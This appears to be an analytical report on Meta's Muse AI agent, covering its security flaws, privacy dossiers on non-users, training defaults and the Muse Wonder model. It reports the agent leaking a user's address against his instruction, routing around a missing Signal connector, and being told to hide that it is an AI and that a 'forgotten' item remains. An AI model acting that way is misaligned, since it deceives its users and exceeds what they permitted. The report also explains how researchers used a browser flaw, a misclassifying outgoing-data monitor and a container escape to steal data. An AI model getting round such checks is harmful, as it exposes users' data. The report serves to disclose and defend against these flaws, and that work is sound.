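Warnings are most useful before a user connects an account. Someone who reads that a flaw in Muse could expose their whole inbox might forward selected messages to Muse instead of connecting the account. This reduces what the user can lose to any flaw, including those nobody has found yet, though it doesn't make flaws less likely.

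A warning can also shift responsibility to the user. After the keyboard sale, Meta defended itself by saying that Robb had given permission. If an attacker reads a user's email through a flaw in Muse, Meta could similarly say that it had warned them. Users can decide how much to connect to Muse, but only Meta can fix its software. They can't learn from a general warning whether it has done so.

### Whether the file-system export was a flaw

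The archive that James received from Muse appeared to hold the complete file system of the Linux environment assigned to his session.

There is a good argument that this was not a security flaw. James did not report finding anyone else's data. Many cloud services let customers copy every file on the machine they use. Meta also built Muse so that an attacker who took over the container would find little of value there, so copying its files should do little harm.

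One reason to call the export a flaw is that Meta's internal documentation and code could help an attacker look for weaknesses. The ease of the export is also worrying. If a plain request is enough to make the agent package everything it can see, text planted in an email might trigger the same export, although an attacker would also have to move the archive somewhere they could reach.

The export looks more like careless packaging than a break-in. It can seem worse because one of the messages Muse generated included a claim of a container escape. James calls that claim unverified, and like Muse's explanations to Robb and Aten, it is weak evidence of what happened. NebuSec did demonstrate a container escape two months later.

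### Shared chats that strangers could open

*Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 20 October that researchers had accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some containing internal company documents. The researchers needed no hacking expertise, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026).

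*Meta Muse: Eine Webseite kaperte den Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the host names in the shared chats' web addresses gave away the chats' contents. A host name is the part of an address that identifies a site, and computers look it up before they connect. Various services record these lookups, and some let researchers search the records. A private link protects a page only as long as outsiders can't discover its address, and these records can expose any secret in the host name.

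This exposure was narrower than an attack on a whole virtual machine, because the people affected had chosen to share something. But someone who sends a link to a colleague has not agreed to publish the chat. The case is in one respect the most serious of the five, because outsiders opened real users' data. In the other four, the public evidence shows only what an attacker could have done.

According to the company documents, employees can connect work accounts to Muse themselves. Columbus found in September that Muse offered no administrator console or other central view for a company's security team. A company that learns of a flaw in Muse may therefore not know which employees use the agent or what they have connected.

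Some monitoring tools would miss part of this access. Many of them look for OAuth grants, the permissions a person gives by approving a request from another app. If an employee instead gives Muse an API key, a string of characters that lets software into a service, there is no grant to find, and the company would have to check the service's own logs.

### NebuSec's chain of flaws

NebuSec's research is the most thorough outside test of Muse's defences so far. A malicious page that Muse opened could alter the user's conversations and stored memories or copy them to an outside server, and the user saw no approval request.

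Muse uses a built-in version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, for side tasks such as turning web pages into PDFs. Cornelißen explains that a flaw in this browser let a malicious page run code inside the agent's container when Muse converted the page to a PDF. The attack did not rely on fooling the language model with hidden instructions, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have stopped it.

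The code then had to get the data past the Sentinel, which miscategorized certain requests and let them through without asking the user. The browser flaw and this mistake were enough to steal the chats and memories.

The researchers also used a flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of the container and reach the passwords and tokens for connected accounts. This gave them full control of the machine, including the credential store, the user's saved files and the Sentinel. They could then send data out without passing the Sentinel's checks.

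NebuSec did not get into other users' machines or the server underneath them. To that extent, Muse's design limited the damage, as Sheasha said it should. That is an achievement, because one bad page did not put millions of accounts at risk at once. But the design would not protect the person whose machine the page took over, and that machine holds nearly everything they have entrusted to Muse.

NebuSec says each of Meta's controls worked as designed. That seems too favorable an account of the Sentinel, which is supposed to decide what may leave the machine and got some of those decisions wrong. Cornelißen describes the result better when he writes that the researchers broke each layer separately and that no layer made up for the failure of the one before it.

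#### What remained after the fixes

NebuSec says it reported the flaws to the Muse team and that the team fixed all of them before NebuSec published its work. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News reported the findings. The claim is probably true, because a security firm has little reason to invent a fix that makes its own discovery less alarming.

It is unknown whether anyone else exploited the flaws before the patches. Cornelißen reports that NebuSec said no real users were affected, while The Hacker News says the write-up does not address whether anyone accessed user data before the patches. Both can be right if NebuSec meant that its own tests harmed nobody. Meta is in the best position to search for earlier attacks, but its records might be incomplete because an attacker with full control of a virtual machine could have altered any logs stored there.

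A patch also doesn't undo an attack that has already happened. If someone had copied a login token, it would keep working until it expired or the user revoked it. Altered memories could last even longer. If an attacker had added a false note that a user's landlord has a new bank account, Muse might still rely on it months after Meta fixed the browser. NebuSec showed that an attacker could change memories, not that anyone had planted such a note, but a full clean-up after a real attack would have to include the agent's memories.

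### Why patches leave agents exposed

Meta needed to fix all three flaws. NebuSec needed the browser flaw for both parts of its attack, so fixing that flaw alone would have blocked the attack as the firm demonstrated it. However, a different flaw in a tool that opens PDFs or email attachments could have given an attacker the same foothold in the container, and the Sentinel's mistake and the kernel flaw would have been just as useful from there.

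More flaws of this kind are almost certain to appear. Chromium and Linux are large projects that have needed security fixes throughout their history, and Muse inherits their vulnerabilities. Cornelißen recommends that developers treat every tool that opens web pages, documents or emails as a possible way in for attackers, and update it as they would an ordinary browser. He also recommends testing agents with malicious files as well as malicious prompts.

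Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) divides a browsing agent's environment into four trust zones: the agent's chat and memory, outside servers such as the one that runs the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. The risk comes from data moving between these zones without adequate controls, and even perfect updates would not remove it.

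Browsers have long addressed part of this problem with the same-origin policy, which normally stops a page from one website from reading what another website shows the user. A recipe page open in one tab can't read the bank statement in the next. An agent weakens this separation because it reads both and works with them in the same conversation. If the user asks it to plan a week of meals within their budget, the agent has to combine a stranger's text with the user's bank balance. The task requires this mixing, so no patch can remove it without also removing the feature.

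Developers can restrict the ways data can leave, but even careful restrictions can have gaps. Willison describes how Anthropic lets Claude's web-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user typed in or that the companion search tool returned. This should stop a malicious page from making Claude leak private answers through a web address. Willison was impressed by the design, but a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a hole in it.

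Muse can send data out in many more ways than through that one tool, including email, purchases and a general-purpose browser. Meta's own Agents Rule of Two would deal with the risk by removing an ability. For example, after reading an unknown page, an agent might lose access to the inbox for the rest of the session, or need approval for everything it sent. The rule would protect users even from undiscovered flaws, as long as an attacker could not switch off the software enforcing it. But it would also stop Muse from doing many of the jobs people installed it for.

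Cornelißen suggests changes that would burden users less. Credentials could expire quickly and carry few rights, so a thief would gain less from them. Meta could also move the outgoing check outside the user's virtual machine, where an attacker who had taken over the machine could not simply disable it. That might be hard to combine with Muse Confidential VM, the version in which only the user is supposed to hold the encryption key. An outside check would have to read outgoing messages to judge their content, so Meta would need a way to run it without gaining access to the user's data itself.

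## What Muse records about people who do not use it

An attacker who copied a user's memories out of Muse, as NebuSec showed was possible, would also get information about the user's friends, relatives and colleagues, most of whom have probably never installed Muse. The agent collects this information during normal use, and TIME and WIRED both reported in early October 2026 that it keeps a record on each person. Muse ran on Muse Spark at the time, but it keeps these records because of instructions Meta wrote into the product, so switching to Muse Wonder would not stop it unless Meta also changed the instructions.

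### How other people's information gets in

An inbox mostly contains messages other people wrote. Their signatures contain phone numbers, and their calendar invitations list the other guests. An address book often holds birthdays and home addresses, and a group chat may contain gossip about someone who isn't in it.

These details are hard to use while they are scattered. In an invented example, Nadia has never used Muse, but her friend Tom has connected his email, calendar and messages to it. In March, Nadia emailed Tom that she has multiple sclerosis and hasn't told her employer. Tom's calendar has an entry for 14 to 28 June, "Nadia in Lisbon, water her plants". Two years ago, Nadia texted him her address so he could post her a book.

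Tom has each of these facts for a good reason. The calendar entry has no address and the text message has no dates, but together the three sources show when a particular flat will be empty and that the woman who lives there has an illness she is hiding from her employer. Tom could have worked this out himself, but he had no reason to. An agent that keeps one record per person combines the facts routinely, before anyone asks about her.

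### What Meta tells Muse to record

Muse keeps records on its user and on the people who come up in chats, messages and emails it has read, according to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which is based on the agent's internal instructions. It updates these records every hour and analyses the day's conversations with the user every night. The records include how the user met each contact, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group.

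WIRED described the same system from prompts that AI safety researcher Karan Joshi had extracted. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) summarises that report. Meta wants Muse to keep "a page for every person in the user's life", including colleagues and even people the user follows. A page may start sparse and fill up over time. Some of the headings are listed below, roughly matched with details from the two reports.

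| Heading | What Muse should record | What Nadia's page might contain (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Where the person lives and what they do | Her full address; works for an insurer |
| History | Past trips, resolved conflicts, recent milestones | Told Tom in March that she has multiple sclerosis; they once fell out over a loan |
| The relationship | How close the two are and what the relationship seems to need | Close since university; Tom usually writes first |
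| In common | Shared interests | Cycling |
| Open Threads | Continuing matters, such as an apartment move | In Lisbon 14 to 28 June; has not told her employer |
| Strengthening | Conversation starters, dates to remember, ways to offer support | Ask how the first treatment went |

Much of this would help Tom, and some of it would help Nadia, who might be glad he remembered her treatment.

Meta also tells Muse to rely only on the evidence it has and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank. This is a sensible rule, given that Muse told a buyer Robb was at home without checking, but it is easier to follow for some headings than for others. Muse can check whether Tom's messages contain Nadia's address, but it always has to guess what a friendship "needs". The evidence is also one-sided. If Tom complained to his sister about the loan, Muse has his version of the quarrel but may not have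 Nadia's.

Carissa Véliz, an associate professor at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, is concerned about what AI systems infer about people, "correctly or incorrectly". A correct inference may reveal something someone had decided not to tell anyone, while an incorrect one may stay on the page because the person best placed to correct it doesn't know the page exists.

The wording of the instructions is well supported. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute TIME's findings, and users can open the files in Muse's file browser. David Singleton wrote on X that Meta wants people to be able to see the files Muse writes "while it thinks about how to serve you better". The instructions are weaker evidence of what any particular page contains, because Muse does not always follow instructions, as Robb found when it gave his address to five of his friends.

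### What the instructions say about influence

The passages about influence concern the user. Meta tells Muse to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to work out which kinds of prompts they respond to. TIME quotes an example from the instructions: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Meta also tells Muse to build its own relationship with the user by adapting how it talks and picking up on inside jokes. It tells Muse "You are becoming someone" and forbids it from ever calling itself an AI in voice mode.

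A nudge can be harmless. Someone who has asked Muse to help them exercise more probably wants reminders when they are likely to work. Knowing when reminders work would also help a company sell things or keep people chatting, and the quoted passages do not rule that out. TIME's word "dossier" and Meta's word "remembers" both describe these files, but neither shows what Meta will do with them.

Joshi, who stays close to the text, thinks Meta wants to understand users' relationships with real people and is "trying to know you like a friend", which he finds creepy. The security critic Paul Walsh goes further in *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (2026), writing that Muse can analyse how to influence people, "including those who've never used it".

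TIME and Tech Times UK quote no passage that directs Muse to influence a non-user. The Strengthening heading comes closest, because Muse uses it to advise Tom on how to treat Nadia. She might receive a kind message that Muse suggested and mind if she found out, but that is very different from Muse studying which messages work on her.

Muse's friendliness affects non-users less directly. People tell friends about other friends, and they may do the same with an agent that remembers their jokes and avoids mentioning that it isn't human.

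### Meta's reply and the "surveillance network" charge

Meta told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to its user, "including information about others that you choose to share", so that it can be a helpful assistant. That description is fair if Tom types, "Nadia is ill, remind me to call her on Friday", but poor if he connects ten years of email to find a receipt. He chose to connect the inbox, but he did not choose to share each fact about Nadia in it, and he has probably forgotten most of them.

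Walsh argues more broadly that people should assume Meta will exploit their information until someone independent proves otherwise. Meta built its business on advertising that uses personal information, and he points to its record, above all the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which millions of Facebook profiles were used for political profiling without consent. Meta can technically look inside Muse's virtual machines, and it trains its models on people's interactions unless they opt out.

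However, TIME reports that Meta says it does not share Muse data with its advertising system or with other Muse agents. If that is true, Nadia will not get ads for multiple sclerosis drugs as a result of Tom's Muse reading her email. And if five of her friends use Muse, their five pages about her will remain separate.

"Network" is therefore the least supported part of Walsh's charge. The closest thing to a network is a system of "shared lessons", in which agents pass on what they have learned, such as when nudges are most persuasive. Meta tells the agents to remove names and other identifying information first. It says it uses the lessons to improve the product and does not pass them directly between virtual machines. A lesson from an unusual case could still reveal something about Nadia if the agent missed an identifying detail, though a lesson about the best time for reminders would not.

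The rest of the charge is better supported. Muse is a commercial product, and knowing people's relationships makes it more valuable whether or not any advertiser sees the data. "Surveillance" is a harsh word for something a user has installed to help them, but it is less harsh from Nadia's perspective, because the software updates a record of her life every hour without her knowledge.

Walsh argues from Meta's history and incentives. These are good reasons to want an outside check, but they do not show that Muse data has reached the advertising system. Meta's statement describes its current practice, which it could change later. Muse Confidential VM should stop Meta from reading Nadia's page, but Tom's Muse would still write it.

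### The people nobody asked

Critics raised privacy concerns before the instructions became public. On 29 September, Global News' *Meta’s AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears* reported experts' worries about data privacy. Three days later, Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US non-profit, warned in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, a duty that today's systems do not have. Nadia is worse off than the user here, because even an agent perfectly loyal to Tom would owe her nothing.

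*Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026), a Cybernews news article, warns specifically about people like Nadia. It reports that 3.9 billion Meta users could feed Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts. That number is best read as an upper limit, since Muse had only about 10 million accounts two weeks later. Even so, if each account had pages on 50 people, Muse would hold 500 million pages, many of them about the same people. The 3.9 billion figure also leaves out people without a Meta account, whose emails can end up in a page just as easily.

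In *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, Wilkins (2026) writes that users are signing away the privacy rights of their friends and family as well as their own. Strictly speaking, Tom cannot sign away Nadia's rights, because his consent can't replace hers. He can only give Muse access to what she sent him, and the permission screen appears only on his phone. Nadia agreed to tell Tom about her illness, but she did not agree to have a company's software read about it.

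Nadia confided in Tom partly because she trusted his judgement about what to repeat. Meta could answer that writing to someone has always carried the risk that they will pass it on, since Tom was free to show her email to his wife. He could also keep a notebook of his friends' birthdays, illnesses and favourite wines, and most people would call him thoughtful. But the notebook would contain only what he decided to write down, and it would stay in his drawer.

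Ordinary email search already processes her messages without her permission. If Tom searches for her name, he gets a list of emails and has to read them himself. The search doesn't write anything new about her, and if he deletes an email, it no longer appears in the results.

Contact uploading is a closer comparison to Muse. When Tom lets an app copy his address book, the company gets Nadia's phone number and perhaps her home address without asking her. Companies have held data about non-users this way for years. But an address book mostly contains contact details, and little about Nadia's health or her quarrels.

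Muse reads messages across several services and records conclusions that no single message contains. Unlike a search index, it can then use those conclusions when it writes to other people. For example, if a mutual friend asks Tom why Nadia isn't coming to dinner, and Muse has permission to reply, it could answer, "She's having treatment that week."

Choosing a more private channel may not keep Muse out either. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, reports that Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted service. The employee knew she had Muse on her phone, but her sister could not have seen or changed the employee's settings. The problem extends beyond Meta. Walsh had made the same objection to ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages, which can expose the conversations of "people who never installed it, never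 consented and will never know".

PolitiFact reports that a California lawsuit accuses Google of giving its Gemini assistant access to Gmail by default, in violation of a 1967 state law against recording confidential communications without consent. Users previously had to allow the access themselves. Muse users also have to turn on its email connector, so this complaint would be harder to bring on their behalf. But under either arrangement, nobody asks the users' correspondents for permission.

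### What a non-user can do

People who do not use Muse can do very little directly about what it records about them. Krištopaitytė reports that there is no way to opt out. Users can read and export Muse's files, wipe its memories and disconnect services. Meta told TIME that each person "stays in control of their Muse" and can tell it to forget specific things. Nadia does not have a Muse, so she cannot use these controls.

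She can ask Tom, if she knows he uses Muse. She may well not know, because messages Muse writes from a user's account can look like the user's own. She would also have to ask every other friend, relative and colleague who might have connected an inbox.

Even a willing friend may not be able to delete everything. If Tom tells Muse to forget Nadia's illness, the chat message in which he mentioned it may remain, and TIME found that Meta instructs Muse not to point this out. Someone who asks an agent to forget a friend's diagnosis would surely want to know that a copy remains, though it is a mild defence of the instruction that Tom can scroll up and see the message.

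Nadia's email is a bigger problem because it stays in Tom's inbox after Muse has forgotten it, and a later hourly update might read it again and restore the entry. It is unclear whether a request to forget prevents this. Tom would do better to disconnect the inbox before wiping the memory, or to give Muse its own email address and forward only messages that contain nothing private about other people.

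Nadia may have another option if she lives in Britain, where people have a legal right to ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. TechRadar's *Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products* reported in November that Muse had launched there and that British data watchdogs were watching it closely. A request for a Muse page would be awkward to fulfil because Meta would have to search for Nadia's name inside users' virtual machines, where its own policies forbid it to look. Her page would also contain Tom's private thoughts about their friendship. With Muse Confidential VM, the encryption that protects Tom's data from Meta should also prevent the company from finding the page and giving Nadia her data.

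## How Meta uses Muse users' data, and what regulators have said

Unlike people such as Nadia, Muse users can refuse to let Meta train its models on their conversations, tell the agent to forget something, or disconnect an account. Most of these controls do less than their names suggest, because copies of the data can exist in places the controls don't affect. Meta announced the controls at the launch in September 2026, when Muse ran on Muse Spark. They are part of the product, so a switch to Muse Wonder would not by itself change them.

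### What stays in the virtual machine and what leaves it

Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2026) has covered AI agents since an update on 23 July, about seven weeks before the launch. The more specific promises about Muse are in the launch documents.

Sheasha calls the user's virtual machine "the system of record" for everything the user puts into Muse, meaning it holds the authoritative copy. Other copies can still exist, because Muse has to send the model whatever the model needs to read. If a user asks Muse to compare two hospital bills, the text of both bills leaves the virtual machine, even if Muse never emails them to anyone.

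XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese article on how Muse's virtual machines work, reports that the browser can also run outside the user's virtual machine and that files persist even though the same machine does not run continuously. Meta therefore has to store users' files between sessions.

The telemetry that Muse sends to Meta can be revealing even if it contains no messages. For example, a record that someone's agent opened a health-records app every night for a week would suggest that they were worried about something. Meta describes the outgoing data as "limited", which doesn't specify what is sent or how much.

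The "shared lessons" that TIME found in Muse's instructions also leave the machine, after the agent removes identifying details. Meta's opt-out applies to training and may not cover these lessons.

According to Grantham-Philips, Meta says Muse learns about users and the people they deal with partly from "public information", so someone who connects few accounts may still find that Muse has information they never gave it.

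### Training is on by default

Meta uses people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models unless they turn this off in the settings, Fried reported on 25 September in *Meta's new motto* (2026). In the European Union, where Muse launched on 7 December, users get a training setting separate from the permissions for their accounts, according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). Users there can let Muse read their email without letting Meta train on their conversations.

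Meta's policy forbids it to look inside users' virtual machines, but it can still train on these conversations because they have to leave the machine for the model to answer. The copy stored on the private machine is protected. What Meta may do with the text it has received depends on the training setting.

How much the default exposes depends on what counts as an interaction. A user who types "book me a haircut" reveals very little. But if the user asks for a summary of a doctor's letter, Muse has to give the model the letter, which arguably becomes part of the interaction. Meta's launch announcement does not define the term, so anyone with a connected inbox has good reason to assume the broader meaning.

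Opting out also has limits. Muse still has to send text to the model in order to work. Opting out probably can't undo past training either, because developers generally have no simple way to remove one person's text from a finished model. It is best to change the setting before connecting anything to Muse.

The choice also applies only to Muse. Fried warns that some of Meta's new privacy protections do not cover people who use its chatbot, Meta AI, through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. A person asking about a medical bill could therefore get different protection depending on which Meta app they use.

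### Purchases can still affect advertising

Meta promises not to share conversations or the contents of the virtual machine with its advertising systems. The promise doesn't cover what happens elsewhere when Muse acts, and Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* that Meta says actions such as purchases could still influence the ads a user sees.

Data about what Muse buys would most likely reach Meta's advertising business through the shop. Many online shops report their sales to Meta to measure how well their ads work, and they could report a purchase made by Muse like any other. If Muse buys a pram, the user might start seeing ads for baby clothes, even though nobody in Meta's advertising business has read the user's conversation with Muse.

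Meta has less reason than usual to want the conversations for advertising. Zuckerberg expects to make money from Muse over time by "taking a small fee from transactions", and Fried points out that this model will not supply the same data for targeted ads. Instead, it gives Meta an incentive to have Muse buy things. That incentive could work against users even if Muse never leaked their data, because the agent already has information on what they earn, what they want and when they tend to give in.

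### The contractors who made phone calls

In late September, several outlets reported that Meta was using human contractors for Muse. The reports are about phone calls, not users' inboxes.

Muse had recently gained the ability to phone US businesses to book a haircut, check whether an item was in stock or get a quote. Meta then tested a "human concierge", in which contractors quietly handled some of the calls, according to a Reuters report quoted in Siegler's *Meta Muse is People* (2026). Koebler's *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (2026) describes the callers as working in a call centre. Meta enrolled half of its employees in the test and let them opt out, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026). One of the calls ended with a racist remark.

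Staff raised privacy objections to Meta's test of human callers, and some warned about where sensitive information could end up (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*). Another employee worried about bad publicity because the test might suggest that Meta's AI was "not good enough so they still need humans".

The privacy objection seems the stronger one. A contractor booking a haircut needs a name and a time, but one moving a hospital appointment might need a date of birth and the reason for the visit, and would hear whatever the receptionist said. Someone who has agreed to let software handle these details has not necessarily agreed to let a stranger in a call centre hear them. The virtual machine doesn't protect them, because the task requires passing them on.

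Landes writes in *Meta's Muse AI Used Human Contractors for Calls* that Meta did not tell users a person might make their calls, and that the calling feature later disappeared. Meta could easily have told users this before each call. Siegler recalls that M, an assistant Facebook tried over a decade ago, also combined software with human workers.

None of this shows that contractors review Muse conversations. But companies that train models often pay people to read and grade samples, and Meta neither promised nor ruled out human review in its launch announcement. If users leave training on, someone may read what they write.

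### What "forget" and disconnecting leave behind

Disconnecting a service stops Muse from reading anything new there, but Muse may already have copied what it read. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026), Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, gives the example of a credit card. An agent with access to the card also gets its past transactions and reads them all within a second. The owner can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has seen.

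Bagheri's point is right when the user has connected a bank or card account, but it doesn't apply to Muse's ordinary checkout, which uses a one-time number and gives the agent no statement to read. When an account is connected, what Muse infers from the transactions may be more sensitive than the transactions themselves. For example, if three years of statements include a payment to the same clinic every other Tuesday, Muse could write in its memory that the user is in therapy. Disconnecting the bank cuts off access to the statements but doesn't remove that note, which is shorter and easier to understand.

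| What the user does | What it stops or removes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Opts out of training | Further use of interactions to train Meta's models | Anything a model has already learned |
| Tells Muse to "forget" something | That item in Muse's memory | The chat message or email it came from |
| Deletes the message history | The conversation | Memories and files Muse made from it |
| Disconnects a service | New reading and new actions there | Notes, downloads and messages Muse has already sent |

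The last column is partly inferred from how the system works, because Meta's announcement does not list what each control leaves behind. To remove as much as possible, a user has to disconnect the service and then delete the relevant chats, files and memories. Revoking Muse's access in the other service's own settings also makes sense, in case Muse still holds a working credential.

Even this affects only the copies that Meta and the user control. When an agent acts for its user, the most damaging copy may be in someone else's inbox. The stranger who received Robb's address, for example, still has it. Washenko reported that Meta suspended the sharing feature, but the company could not make anyone forget or delete what they had already read in the shared chats that researchers opened in October.

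### What Muse Confidential VM would change

For now, users have to rely on Meta's policy to keep the company out of their virtual machines. David Singleton, the Meta vice president who replied to Robb, has acknowledged that the company could still technically look inside. An employee can break a policy, and a court can order a company to hand over data it can read. Muse Confidential VM should remove Meta's ability to look inside by encrypting the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. Zuckerberg had promised something similar in August, in a 6,500-word manifesto that said people should have a "fully private mode for personal agents".

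*Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, an essay on a different Meta product, explains that end-to-end encryption is not enough for this because the computer running an AI model needs the unencrypted text to answer. Meta therefore plans to use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep data secret even from the computer's owner. The keys would be on users' devices. In such a design, the user's device typically checks that the protected machine is running the expected software before releasing the key.

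Muse makes this harder because its model runs outside the user's virtual machine. If Meta protected only that machine, it could still read everything the agent sent to the model. Meta says Confidential VM will cover conversations with Muse as well as stored data, so the computers running the model would presumably need the same protection. Meta already does this for Incognito Chat, whose AI runs on protected AMD and Nvidia hardware.

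If Confidential VM works as promised, it would largely prevent Meta from training on users' conversations, because Meta couldn't read them. But if Meta really has no key, it also can't recover the data of users who lose theirs.

Confidential VM would not stop Muse from disclosing data. Muse has to read its user's email in plain text to do its job, and it can send whatever it can read. Robb's address would still have gone to the buyer. An attacker who took over the agent from inside, as NebuSec did, would also see the decrypted data. Encryption also can't protect people from being recorded. Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses, and Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Fried that confidential processing does not solve the problem of cameras and microphones in everyday devices.

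Meta said in September that Confidential VM would arrive "later this year", but it does not appear to have shipped by early December. Until it ships, nobody outside Meta can test its planned benefits on Muse.

### Muse and OpenAI's dots

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released a rival to Muse called dots at the end of September. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work in the apps a user connects. Users can set rules for what a dot may do by itself, and a separate check runs before it acts. The design and most of the terms are similar to Muse's.

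| | Muse | OpenAI's dots |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent builds its own memory from conversations and connected services | A dot can share memory with ChatGPT, and the user can turn this off |
| Deletion | Users can delete messages and tell Muse to forget things | Users can ask OpenAI to delete personal information, with rights that vary by place |
| Information already received | May survive a disconnection | Remains after the user turns off memory sharing, unless deleted separately |
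| Training | On by default, with an opt-out | OpenAI gives ChatGPT users control over training; its terms for dots may differ |

The link with ChatGPT is the most important difference. Someone who has used ChatGPT for years may have told it about their health, marriage and job, and a dot could start with much of that information on its first day. Muse has no such archive of conversations, but its users can connect Instagram and Facebook, which may hold just as much personal information.

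The two differ little on deletion. Grantham-Philips reports that turning off sharing between a dot and ChatGPT does not automatically delete what the dot has already received, so Bagheri's problem also occurs in another company's product.

The comparison is less certain for training. OpenAI's *consumer privacy* page lets ChatGPT users manage how the company uses their data and says the company tries to remove personal identifiers from its training sets. OpenAI wrote those terms before it released dots. Removing identifiers also helps less with an agent than with a chatbot, because an inbox contains more context. An email about a rare illness in a small town can identify the patient without naming anyone.

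### Official responses

TechRadar reported in November that Meta had drawn attention from British data watchdogs, but this did not amount to an investigation or a finding that Meta broke the law.

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from groups with no enforcement power. In her 2 October post for EPIC, Schroeder wrote that many people wondered whether Muse was just another way for Meta to collect as much personal data as possible. Headlines about "privacy concerns" sometimes mix such criticism with regulators' judgements.

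The launch in the European Union is subject to the GDPR, the bloc's data protection law, which lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for serious violations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission normally leads the regulation of Meta under the GDPR because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin.

A regulator could also check claims that users cannot verify themselves. A user can see that the training switch is off, but not whether Meta has left their conversations out of its training data. They also cannot tell how long Meta keeps the text that Muse sends to the model, or whether an employee has ever opened their virtual machine. Meta's internal records should contain this information, and European regulators have the power to demand them.

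## What the Muse Wonder model changes

The same data protection rules apply to Muse whichever model runs it, but a new model can change how the agent behaves, including what it tells other people and when it stops to ask. Meta made promises about both when it released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026. The September incidents are not evidence for or against those promises, because Muse was running on Muse Spark at the time.

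### Active Memory

Active Memory is Meta's name for "carrying important context about you across conversations" and retrieving the details a task calls for. A language model does not normally learn from its conversations with users, so the software around it saves notes and later adds some of them to the model's input. Muse already kept such notes with Muse Spark, so Muse Wonder is presumably better at choosing what to save and when to look it up.

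Better memory can protect privacy, because an agent also has to remember what its user has forbidden. A model that reliably recalled Robb's instruction to stop giving out his address would have been less likely to send it again after the Toronto sale, unless the address came from a saved reply template.

The same skill creates new ways to disclose too much. Suppose a woman tells Muse on Monday that she has a job interview with a competitor on Thursday. On Wednesday, she asks it to move Thursday's meeting with her manager. An agent that has forgotten Monday's chat can only write that she is unavailable, but one with a good memory can find the real reason, which is highly relevant to the request but which she would certainly not want in the email.

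Mistakes can also last longer. If Muse wrongly infers from one email that a user has separated from her husband, it may still be acting on that error months later, when she has no idea where the error came from.

Meta's main evidence for Active Memory is MemoryBench, an internal benchmark. *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark* (2026), an article from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that checks claims about AI, lists scores of 85.6 for Muse Wonder, 81.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 81.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model card, Meta's technical summary of the model, does not give the number of items in the test. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, a four-point lead could easily be chance on a test of 200 questions but probably not on one of 2,000. A memory score is also little evidence of discretion, and the woman with the interview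 needs a model that can find the detail and then leave it out.

### Active Focus

Active Focus is Meta's name for the model's ability to keep working when a task gets hard. Muse Wonder is meant to try other approaches, recover from errors and ask for clarification when it needs to. According to Meta, it also checks with the user "before following through on anything important".

A more persistent model could avoid failures like the abandoned ticket watch that a Meta employee reported before the launch. It would presumably have continued the task or alerted the employee to the problem. A model that checks its work might also detect that it has attached the wrong file to an email before sending it.

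Persistence is riskier when the obstacle is deliberate. A website that times out and a folder the user has refused to share can both reach the model as a failed tool call, but the model should try another route only for the website. When the Reuters testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on a Mac, it got around the missing connector. A more persistent agent might find such a route without being asked, while working on something else. There is no public evidence that Muse Wonder does this.

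Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake over 50 steps. According to Pogorelec (2026) in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, Meta acknowledges in the card that the model makes errors in multi-step reasoning. Muse Wonder may correct some of these errors as it works, but it can't take back an email it has already sent.

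The check-ins should limit the damage, but only if the model identifies which actions are important. Selling a keyboard for $10 looks trivial by price, yet it brought a stranger to Robb's building. If a standing permission already meets the Sentinel's requirements, the only remaining safeguard may be the model's decision to ask the user.

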